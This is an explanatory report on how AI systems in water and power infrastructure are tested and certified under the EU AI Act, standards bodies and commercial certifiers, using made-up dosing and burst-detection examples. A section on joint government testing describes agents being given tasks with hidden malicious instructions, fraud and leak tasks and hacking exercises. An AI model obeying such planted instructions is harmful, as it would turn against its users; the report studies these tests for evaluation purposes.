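For robustness, the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. The provider may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans, so the dosing model itself need not handle a broken sensor if a conventional controller takes over safely. Systems that keep learning need protection against feedback loops. For example, if the dosing model learns from plant records that include its own past doses, a few months of slight overdosing may teach it that the higher dose is normal.

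For cybersecurity, the system must resist unauthorised attempts to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. If the system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions, the Omnibus treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The provider still has to show that the model is accurate and robust.

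Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit its intended purpose. A provider that measures 94 per cent and only then sets the threshold at 93 per cent would breach this rule. Choosing 93 per cent at the start could comply, unless an authority successfully argued that such a threshold does not suit drinking water.

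The provider may test the system under real conditions before sale, alone or with a future operator, if it follows a real-world testing plan. A dosing supplier could, for example, run its model at a waterworks for a year without letting it control the pump.

### Providers assess themselves

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires that providers of AI for infrastructure in Annex III "shall follow" a procedure based on internal control, without a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a member state. The Omnibus replaced only paragraph 3 of the article, on regulated products, so the rule for infrastructure in paragraph 2 still stands. The provider of the dosing model therefore assesses its own compliance, and no outsider has to repeat its tests before sale.

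Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act, then uses its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that the design, development and later monitoring match the documentation. The documentation has to include dated and signed test reports, so the market surveillance authority can ask for them later, when the model may already be in use, for example to dose drinking water.

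An infrastructure provider can assess itself without using any standard, but the rules are stricter for some other systems. A provider of high-risk biometric AI needs a notified body if it has not fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. If the maker of a regulated product has a self-assessment option that depends on standards, it may use that option only if it has applied standards or specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

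This is hard to justify when a bad dosing model could harm a whole town. A shortage of assessors may partly explain it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to infrastructure, but must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. In the meantime, a waterworks can ask for an independent test in its contract, or for an audit against BSI's A5 catalogue once that is final.

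A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are exempt if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The dosing supplier could describe in advance how the model adjusts to each spring's readings and how far its performance may change. An unplanned switch to another kind of model would probably need a new assessment.

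A waterworks that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier must then provide sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. An operator that wants to adapt a general forecasting tool for dosing should look for such a clause before buying.

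### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

The requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Union's stated reason was that late standards, missing guidance and delays in setting up national authorities would have made compliance unnecessarily expensive.

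The EU now handles AI in machinery separately. The Commission must add requirements corresponding to those of the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of a pump with a built-in AI safety function may therefore find its test duties in the Machinery Regulation.

Systems already on the market can remain exempt from the new requirements for longer. A supplier that lawfully sells at least one unit before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model as long as the design does not change. Suppose a company first sells its dosing model in November 2027. A private waterworks could buy an identical one in 2029, and the supplier would not have to declare the model's accuracy under Article 15.

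A significant design change ends this grace period. It is unclear whether retraining always counts as one, so a supplier might avoid a useful update to keep the grace period, leaving the model unchanged as the river changes. A buyer can deal with this by asking when the first unit went on sale and by writing a contract that requires the Article 15 information and any necessary retraining.

### From "appropriate" to a measurement

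Harmonised standards are supposed to make the Act's general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, testable. Suppose two suppliers both call their model's accuracy appropriate. One counts any dose within 10 per cent of the correct value as accurate and reports the average score for the year. The other allows 5 per cent and reports the score for the worst season. The same model might score 99 per cent with the first method and 93 per cent with the second.

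A standard could require both suppliers to state the permitted error, the water conditions, the number of cases and the statistical uncertainty, so that the waterworks could compare their figures. It could hardly set 99 per cent as the pass mark, because it also has to work for credit scoring and traffic lights, but it can prescribe how the provider derives a pass mark from the possible harm.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards at the Commission's request. Until the EU's Official Journal has cited the finished versions, a provider may use the drafts as a guide but has to justify its own reading of the Act.

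| Document | Subject | Article of the Act | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Comment period in Serbia closed on 6 January 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Public enquiry in Germany until 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Public enquiry in Germany from 15 May to 15 July 2026 |
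| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Formal vote closed on 11 June 2026 |

The dates for the cybersecurity draft come from DIN (2026), which also lists the draft on human oversight. The date for risk management comes from CEN-CENELEC (2026), and the date for accuracy and robustness comes from *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), a project page from ISS, the Serbian standards body. In June 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) still listed the cybersecurity draft as not harmonised.

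The draft on accuracy and robustness matters most for reliability. ISS describes the draft's requirements as high-level and horizontal (applying across sectors), and mentions adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. The draft is therefore unlikely to set a maximum error for chlorine doses, and a waterworks supplier will probably have to work out the permitted error, the relevant disturbances and the pass mark itself.

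The cybersecurity draft lists measures against the five dangers in Article 15 and includes a section on generative AI. For data poisoning, for example, it groups the measures into preventing an attack, detecting it, responding to it, resolving the damage and controlling the effects. According to DIN's project page, the draft covers only the security of AI itself, not conventional cybersecurity, so the supplier of the dosing model would need other standards for passwords and network connections.

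The testing chapter covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality and red teaming. It has sections on what the attacker is assumed to know and which events in the system's life trigger tests. According to its published summary, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding on technical solutions, but the section on acceptance criteria shares a single page with four other headings. That leaves hardly any room for numerical limits for individual uses, so the provider will still have to set and defend most of them.

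The quality management standard gives an idea of how long the remaining steps take. Its public enquiry ended on 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and a June catalogue entry gave 4 August as the publication date, more than six months later. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would appear in late January 2027, about ten months before the rules apply to infrastructure, and the Official Journal would still have to cite it.

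CEN plans to develop standards faster. Under the reforms in its *Improving the EN Development Process*, a draft that succeeds at the enquiry will normally go straight to publication, and will need a formal vote only if the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry. The first reforms start in the last quarter of 2026, but they may do little to speed up drafts that attract many technical comments.

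A supplier that needs test data from every season has to start measuring by early December 2026 to cover a full year before 2 December 2027.

### What an ISO/IEC certificate covers

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have written documents on AI that cover very different things. A buyer who sees only "ISO/IEC" and a number in a brochure may not notice these differences.

| Document | What it examines | What it could show about the dosing supplier |
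|---|---|---|
| 42001 | The organisation's management system for AI | The company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its work |
| 42006 | The bodies that certify such management systems | The certifier meets requirements for this work |
| 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | The model withstands a defined range of input changes |
| TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Engineers have considered how an AI error could lead to physical harm |
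| 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | The company has considered attacks such as poisoning |

Of these, 42001 is the one companies are commonly certified against. A certified supplier must set objectives for its AI, assess risks and correct problems. Suppose its objective is for a waterworks' model to get 98 per cent of doses right, but in spring the model gets only 93 per cent right. The supplier records the shortfall, investigates it and plans to retrain the model by autumn. The auditor may find that the management system worked as intended, although the model still gets 7 per cent of doses wrong.

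The auditor may never have looked at that model. If the supplier sells 12 models and the auditor picks three at random to see how staff apply the procedures, the dosing model has a 75 per cent chance of being left out. A certificate still has some value, because a company that measures its models and follows up on problems is more likely to find the weakness in spring than one that does neither. But the waterworks also needs test results for its own model.

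Certifiers sell management-system certification and performance testing as separate services. The British Standards Institution (the "BSI" in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*) already certified management systems under 42001. In October 2026 it added an assessment of how well a company manages a particular product's risks, and a test of whether a language-model application performs as intended. Only the language-model test measures performance directly, and it covers chatbots and summarisation tools, not a model that sets chlorine doses.

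ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, which should make those certificates more consistent. The audit still covers the organisation and does not test its models. DIN, the German standards body, opened the draft European adoption of 42006 for comment until 24 September 2026.

The 24029 series comes closest to such a test. Part 1 is an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. A supplier could use these methods to prove that a 2 per cent error in the turbidity reading never changes the dose by more than 5 per cent. The proof would not cover muddy water in which the sensor is often off by 10 per cent.

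TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in systems that protect people from physical harm. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, engineers can apply existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. In Class III, they cannot yet identify a sufficient set of methods. A short decision tree for the chlorine dose might belong in Class I, because an engineer can read and test every branch, but a large neural network would be harder to place there.

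TR 5469 also considers how closely the AI is involved in a safety function. If an independent limit and a low-chlorine alarm protect the water supply, engineers can base much of the safety case on those safeguards instead of the model. But TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements that a company could be certified against. Its successor, TS 22440, should add such requirements but was still in development in 2025.

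ISO/IEC 27090, which was a draft in 2025, gives guidance on security threats and failures in AI systems. A supplier can use it to list attacks to test, but following the guidance does not show that a system passes those tests.

None of these documents by itself gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC wrote their own quality management standard, although ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. As Smith explains, quality in the European standard means compliance with the whole Act. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company has more freedom to set its own objectives.

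### A continuous audit, step by step

ETSI's TS 104 008 sets out a method for models that keep changing, in which software repeatedly measures whether an AI system still meets its requirements. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes how the method works. The example in the table is made up.

| Step | What happens | Dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The provider collects all requirements from laws, standards and contracts in one specification | The AI Act, the contract with the waterworks and the plant's rules for chlorine |
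| Metrics | It translates them into properties that software can measure | Share of doses within 5 per cent of the correct value; share of turbidity readings above the range in the training data |
| Thresholds | It sets limits for each metric | At least 98 per cent of doses; at most 3 per cent of readings |
| Triggers | It defines when an assessment starts | On the first of each month, after each update, and when too many readings are out of range |
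| Evidence | Software collects logs, test results and data samples | The last 500 doses, the chlorine measured downstream and the version of the model |
| Status | Software compares the evidence with the thresholds and updates the result | Conforming or not conforming, with a link to the requirement concerned |

On 1 March, 494 of the last 500 doses are right (98.8 per cent), and the model conforms. On 19 March, melting snow reaches the river, and 6 per cent of turbidity readings exceed the range in the training data, which triggers an extra assessment. Now only 479 of the last 500 doses are right (95.8 per cent), so the status changes to not conforming.

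The specification requires each system to have named people responsible for its risks. In this case, the responsible engineer switches the plant to its conventional controller and has the model retrained. The new version then runs without controlling the pump, and its 500 proposed doses trigger the next assessment. If 493 are right, the model conforms again. If the waterworks had checked only monthly, it would have noticed the problem 13 days later, on 1 April.

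Even with this method, an assessment can give the wrong result by chance. A model that is right only 97 per cent of the time would still reach the minimum of 490 correct doses in about 11 per cent of assessments. A model that is right 98.5 per cent of the time meets the requirement but would miss the minimum in about 14 per cent of assessments. Over 12 independent monthly assessments, this more accurate model would have an 83 per cent chance of wrongly failing at least once.

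The provider could repeat the assessment with 500 fresh doses before changing the status. This would reduce the chance of a wrongful failure within the year to about 20 per cent, but it would also raise the chance of passing from about 11 to 22 per cent for the model that is right 97 per cent of the time. Checking more doses each time reduces both errors. For a serious drop like the one in March, the plant should switch to its conventional controller at once and repeat the assessment afterwards.

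The method works better for chlorine doses than for generator forecasts, because a forecast's accuracy may not be known for up to 30 days.

The provider can review the results itself or give an outside auditor access to the evidence through a secure interface. A certification body can also use the data to keep a certificate up to date. Under the AI Act, self-assessment is enough for infrastructure, but providers must also monitor their systems after sale. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. A provider that already runs such assessments would have much of the evidence for that plan.

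### The American framework and its additions

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's testing requirements for infrastructure. Its standards institute, NIST, publishes voluntary frameworks. The main one, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the dosing model, "map" would include describing the river and the people who depend on the water, and "measure" would include choosing metrics and documenting the tests. The framework does not set a required error rate.

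NIST plans to adapt the framework to power stations, waterworks and other infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced the start of this work on 7 April. The planned profile should help operators choose risk management practices and then state their requirements in a form developers can act on. It will also take account of old equipment, widely spread sites and limited resources. This would help because, as CISA and its partners noted in the OT principles, AI standards mostly fit office IT.

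The note names several properties that infrastructure needs. Three of them would be fairly easy to test at a waterworks.

| Property | Meaning | Possible test of the dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic behaviour | The same input always leads to the same output | Replay 1,000 recorded readings twice and compare the doses |
| Graceful degradation | Performance falls gradually when something goes wrong | Disconnect one sensor at a time and measure how far the dose is off |
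| Fail-safe operation | A failure leads to a safe state | Cut the model's connection and check that the conventional controller takes over |

A deterministic model that underdoses in muddy water will do so every time, although testers can at least reproduce the error. Most language models would fail the replay test in their usual settings. A graceful decline can be dangerous if nobody notices it, which is presumably why Sheh and Stanley mention systems that degrade "gracefully and transparently" while alerting their supervisors.

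The note also gives the example of a plant monitoring system that checks for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity". This resembles the check on turbidity readings in the continuous audit, but the note does not specify how many test cases a region needs to count as verified.

In the concept note, NIST asks for input to the profile, specifically examples of AI in infrastructure, sources of confusion and gaps in practical guidance. The note gives no date for a draft. An operator can already put the three properties into a contract, but it has to define its own tests and limits.

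Two other NIST projects deal with security. One is the Cyber AI Profile, which NIST published as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. A waterworks could use it to identify which parts of its security programme to change when it introduces an AI model.

The control overlays are more detailed and adapt the controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy measures, to particular uses of AI. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The dosing model would fall under predictive AI. One control could limit who may replace the model file, and an auditor could test this by trying to replace it from an ordinary staff account.

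## How do national guidance and international standards compare when applied to one system?

A made-up water utility serves 60,000 people through a network of 24 zones. It wants to buy a model that reads the pressure in each zone every minute, looks for burst pipes and recommends which valves to close. A shift operator in the control room approves or rejects each recommendation.

If the model misses a burst, water may flood a street until residents report it, and the falling pressure can draw dirt into the pipes. If it reports a burst that isn't there, the shift operator may cut off a hospital or the hydrants that firefighters need. The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI include a pressure sensor in a water monitoring system, so the supplier should expect the EU's AI Act to apply in full.

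### Five sources, one model

| | What to test | Who sets the pass mark | What evidence counts | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OT principles | The whole system, in stages from test bench to live network | The utility | Test results, logs, the supplier's answers | The utility | The utility stays with, or returns to, conventional control |
| BSI's A5 draft | Mainly the procedures and safeguards around the model | BSI sets the criteria; the audited company probably sets any numbers | Documents, records, interviews, repeated tests | An independent auditor | A negative finding in the audit report |
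| ETSI's EN 304 223 | Security, including attacks and unexpected inputs | The supplier and the utility | Security test results, documentation, file hashes | The supplier and the utility, ideally with independent testers | A company that misses a requirement cannot claim to follow the standard |
| AI Act and its draft standards | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The supplier, before testing | Technical documentation with signed test reports | The supplier, and later perhaps the market surveillance authority | The supplier may not sell the model until it complies |
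| NIST's planned profile | Not settled; fail-safe operation and graceful degradation are candidates | Probably the utility | Not settled | Nobody outside, because use is voluntary | Nothing, unless a contract provides for it |

Only the AI Act row is binding, and not before December 2027. The A5 and NIST rows may still change.

No authority in the table decides how many bursts the model may miss. The supplier sets one pass mark under the AI Act and the utility sets another under the OT principles, and nobody has to reconcile them. If the supplier requires the model to find 90 per cent of bursts and the utility needs 95, a model that finds 93 per cent passes the first test and fails the second, even though both companies have followed the texts. The utility therefore has to write its own figure into the contract before it signs, or it may have to pay for a compliant model that it cannot use.

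### One missed burst

On a freezing February night, an iron main bursts and the model fails to detect it. In the supplier's tests, the model had detected 186 of 200 past bursts, or 93 per cent. Only 10 of those bursts happened in frost, and the model had missed 6 of them.

The AI Act requires the supplier to declare the model's accuracy, but the 93 per cent figure, though correct, doesn't show that the model is weak in frost. ETSI's provisions on disclosing limitations and failure modes would reveal this only if someone at the supplier had sorted the results by temperature. A utility that followed the OT principles could test the model on its own records of winter bursts before buying it. An auditor using A5 could ask whether the supplier had defined the conditions of use and tested the model in all of them. The check for untested conditions in NIST's concept note could have warned the control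 room that the model had been trained on very little data from frosts.

These checks take place at different times, from before the sale to the night of a burst, so a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. They also cover different causes of a missed burst. For example, an intruder might hide a burst by feeding the model yesterday's normal readings. The attack tests under ETSI's standard might reveal that danger, but replaying old bursts would not.

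### Where the texts pull apart

"Operator" has different meanings in ETSI's standard and the AI Act. In ETSI's standard, the operator is the utility. The AI Act calls the utility a "deployer" and uses "operator" as a collective term that also covers the supplier, importers and distributors. A contract clause that makes "the operator" responsible for repeating tests could therefore mean the utility or the supplier, so the contract should use company names.

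The meaning of "safety" varies even more. The OT principles use it to mean protection from physical harm, while government institutes that test language models also call an agent safe when it refuses to help with fraud. A supplier's brochure may therefore call a model "safety-tested" when the tests did not cover physical harm such as street flooding.

Retraining causes a more practical conflict. The OT principles recommend refining models with new plant data, and after the missed burst the utility would like to add its winter readings. If it retrains the model itself, it takes on a developer's duties under ETSI's standard, and also a provider's duties under the AI Act if the change is substantial. It can avoid most of these duties by sending its readings to the supplier, which can plan for such updates in its own assessment.

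### What the utility has to decide alone

The tolerable rate of missed bursts depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false recommendation. In this example, the network has 40 bursts a year and the supplier offers two settings.

| | Higher alarm threshold | Lower alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts found | 36 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| False recommendations a year | 60 | 200 |

With the lower threshold, the system finds 2 more bursts a year but makes 140 more false recommendations. Checking each false recommendation costs €50 in staff time. One in 20 also leads the shift operator to make a needless closure that costs €2,000, which adds an average of €100 per false recommendation. The extra false recommendations therefore cost €21,000 a year, and the lower threshold pays off only if finding a burst early saves more than €10,500 on average. Savings may be that large for a main under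 a shopping street but not for a small pipe under a field, so the utility may want different thresholds in different zones.

It then has to check whether the model meets the chosen rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model misses fewer than 10 per cent of bursts, it needs 29 bursts without a miss, which would take about nine months of operation. A single zone has fewer than two bursts a year, so the same test there would take 17 years.

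The utility can speed this up by opening hydrants, which also lowers the pressure. But a hydrant opens within seconds, while a crack may grow for days, so these trials provide little evidence about slow leaks.

The agencies and NIST both want a failing system to end up in a safe state, but which state is safe is another local decision. A valve on the only main to a hospital is usually safer open, even if water is running into the street, but one on a main above an underground station may be safer closed. Someone who knows the network has to decide for each valve.

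### Who offers independent checks?

A utility that doesn't want to rely on the supplier's own assessment can ask for an outside one. Germany's TÜV inspection organisations will offer a joint certification programme for AI in regular operation from 2027, according to ap Verlag. In September, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) gave the start date as the end of 2026. The British Standards Institution announced three schemes on 14 October 2026 and also sells a service for testing models and data sets.

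| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Use for the pressure model |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV: AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements | None if the model is high-risk |
| TÜV: AI Risk Coverage | The risks of a particular use and how the provider limits them, from documents and a site visit | Useful, but without independent technical tests |
| TÜV: AI Assurance | The same, plus independent tests of selected properties | The closest match |
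| British Standards Institution: biometric AI | Conformity with the AI Act | None |
| British Standards Institution: language models | Quality of an application's answers | None |
| British Standards Institution: AI risk management | How a company controls the risks of one product | Useful, but does not count missed bursts |
| British Standards Institution: AI Performance | Claims about a model's performance, bias and robustness | Possible, depending on the tests agreed |

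AI Assurance tests only "selected" properties, so the utility would have to make sure that the tests cover missed bursts. The programme's managers give robustness to unexpected inputs as an example of a tested property. The three pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a care advice service. None runs a water or power network, so the assessors may have little experience with either.

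TÜV SÜD, one of the TÜV companies, works with the testing firm QuantPi, whose platform estimates a system's performance within stated confidence limits. According to lifePR's *TÜV SÜD und QuantPi bündeln Kompetenzen für sichere KI*, the method needs neither the model's parameters nor its training data. That would suit a utility whose supplier keeps both secret, because counting missed bursts requires only pressure readings and the model's recommendations, though the method would probably not reveal a backdoor. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal that a German project has produced for systems below the high-risk threshold.

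None of these certificates replaces the supplier's duties under the AI Act. TÜV SÜD's voluntary certificate does not replace the EU declaration of conformity or entitle a manufacturer to use the CE mark, according to PresseBox. Biometric Update reports that the British Standards Institution is not yet a notified body for its biometric scheme, so that service only prepares companies for the formal assessment.

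### Sellers' claims

The TÜV-Verband, whose members sell AI testing, supports its programme with a survey of 1,009 members of the public, which the pollster forsa conducted on its behalf. In the survey, 73 per cent of respondents called voluntary certification important. Asked whom they trusted most to test AI reliably, 55 per cent named independent testing organisations and 6 per cent named manufacturers. The answers show public support for independent testing, but not whether it finds faults that suppliers miss. The mistakes that Schweighofer and colleagues found in their audits are better evidence that it does.

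TÜV-Verband also has a stake in the law. According to its entry in the German lobbying register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), it followed the amendment of the AI Act on behalf of testing bodies. This interest is legitimate and public, but it is relevant when a buyer weighs the association's calls for more outside testing.

The British Standards Institution goes further in its advertising. Association for Advancing Automation's *BSI System Integration Service* advertises the institution's AI Performance service to operators of critical infrastructure, among others, by claiming that internal testing and self-assessment "alone are no longer sufficient". The claim is defensible as a warning about weak evidence, but it would be wrong as a description of the law, because the AI Act lets suppliers of infrastructure AI assess themselves. A brochure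 for the same service by BSI Group (2026), the institution's trading name, claims that the service raises the value of company takeovers by up to 15 per cent, a figure that a water utility can ignore.

BSI Group also writes standards. IT Brief New Zealand reports that it led the experts who drafted the European quality management standard for AI, alongside regulators, academics and civil society. In webinar slides, BSI Group (2026) presents certification under that standard as a potential route to presumed conformity with the AI Act. According to BSI Group's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it will not both advise and certify the same client where a conflict of interest may arise. This policy protects individual audits, but a certifier still has a general interest in standards that call for certificates.

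TÜV Austria's joint venture for certifying AI is in a similar position. In TÜV Austria's *Vertrauenswürdige KI*, the venture's managing director tells companies that they need not wait for finished standards, and the text says the venture's experts help write those standards. This advice is reasonable for a utility that wants to know now whether a model works, but riskier for a supplier that hopes to reuse the certificate under the AI Act, since the final standards may require different tests.

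In National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*, a director of the British Standards Institution, itself a certifier, warned of "radically different levels of assessment" among certifiers. He had a commercial interest, since he was promoting a standard for them, but there is other evidence that the profession is young. A British consortium for AI assurance will spend its first year drafting a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills that assessors need, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

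### Would two testers reach the same verdict?

A certificate is of little use if another competent tester would have refused to issue it. Government AI institutes have studied this problem together, but in language models, not water or power systems. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, according to Britain's AISI (2026).

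The first joint exercise, described in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), was a proof of concept. In the second, the institutes examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third dealt with AI agents and was the largest. Its main purpose was to learn about test methods rather than to rank models, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

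In one part, led by Singapore, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some were openly harmful, some contained a hidden malicious instruction, and some were harmless but easy to handle carelessly. The models acted as agents and used simulated tools. People marked each result as a pass or a fail, and two other language models also acted as judges.

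The better agent passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the other passed 23 per cent. With 156 tasks, the margin of error for one language is about 8 percentage points, so many differences between languages may be due to chance.

The disagreements between judges matter more for a tester. One judge model disagreed with the human markers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Both tended to be more lenient than people. If 46 of 100 tasks should pass, but the judge wrongly passes 18 failures and wrongly fails 6 passes, the reported pass rate is 58 per cent instead of 46. The human markers sometimes disagreed with each other as well. When an agent started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, while some judge models passed it. The water utility has to make a similar decision before its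 tests, such as whether the model passes if it finds the right burst but recommends closing three valves when four are needed.

Models also passed some tests for the wrong reason. Hidden malicious instructions succeeded less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi, rather than more careful, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Similarly, a pressure model that hardly ever recommends closing a valve would do very well in a test that counts only needless closures.

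In the other part, led by the British institute, testers from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two models the same hacking exercises. They agreed on a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of exercise collection affected the success rate far more than anything else. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly helped. Making the outputs more random made one model perform worse. The detailed results and the closing summary differ on which model this was, and the detailed results are the better source.

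Faults in the test environment were common. On one of the two collections, a search for typical error messages found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. In one exercise, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone ruined four of ten attempts. The models could have worked around many of these faults, so not every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded. Similarly, if a simulated valve on the utility's test bench returns an error, the log may show a failed recommendation even though the model was right, and someone has to read the log to notice.

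The members have started to turn such lessons into common practice. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached what NIST (2026) calls a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. Germany may soon contribute more. According to the October survey by TÜV-Verband and BSI, it has founded its own AI safety and security institute, which for now consists of BSI and Bundesnetzagentur. The same office would then write A5 and compare test methods with other countries.

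### Is it too many documents?

Operators complain about overlapping rules even when no AI is involved. In June, Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected to BSI's requirements for the security evidence that critical infrastructure operators must submit every three years. If requirements overlap or may not apply, the operator must tell BSI immediately and cannot plead uncertainty later, but BSI has no deadline to answer. Bitkom argues that this leaves operators and their auditors with all the risk of misinterpreting the requirements. Its members would benefit from lighter duties, but the argument is sound, because an operator's evidence could fall due before BSI answers.

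The pressure model could lead to the same difficulty. A utility needs to know before winter whether retraining the model makes the utility a provider.

Applying these documents together duplicates paperwork more than testing, because different readers need the same trial described in different terms. One trial on past bursts, documented with the model version, the conditions, the number of cases and every miss, can serve as evidence under the OT principles, in an A5 audit and, if the supplier uses it, under the AI Act. The attack tests under ETSI's standard can also support the supplier's cybersecurity case.

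Published mappings save some of that work. BSI Group (2026) matches clauses of the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 to articles of the AI Act. For example, it links the standard's clause on performance evaluation to the Act's plan for monitoring a system after sale. This helps a supplier find the right file, but it doesn't show that the file is sufficient. A company that reviews its models once a year might satisfy its 42001 auditor, but a yearly review of a burst model would miss an entire winter of poor results.

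There is some evidence that companies use the German catalogues. An auditor at usd said in August 2025 that audits based on BSI's criteria were already under way in the financial sector, and usd now advertises audits that refer to A5, which is still a draft. Both statements come from a firm that sells the audits. *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* reports that in the TÜV-Verband and BSI survey, 51 per cent of companies that use or plan to use AI called independent certification an important criterion when choosing a product, but only 42 per cent reported checking their AI suppliers. These figures cover businesses in general and don't show which of the five texts a waterworks uses.

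Merging all the texts into one document would not help the utility much. A single committee would need security specialists, who know how an intruder could falsify pressure readings, and plant engineers, who know what happens when a valve closes too fast. Every amendment would have to wait for both groups. Bitkom makes a more modest proposal, that BSI name the recognised audit standards as the basis and present BSI's own requirements as additions to them. For the pressure model, the utility would then produce one main test report with a short supplement for each further text, which a utility with a handful of engineers could manage.
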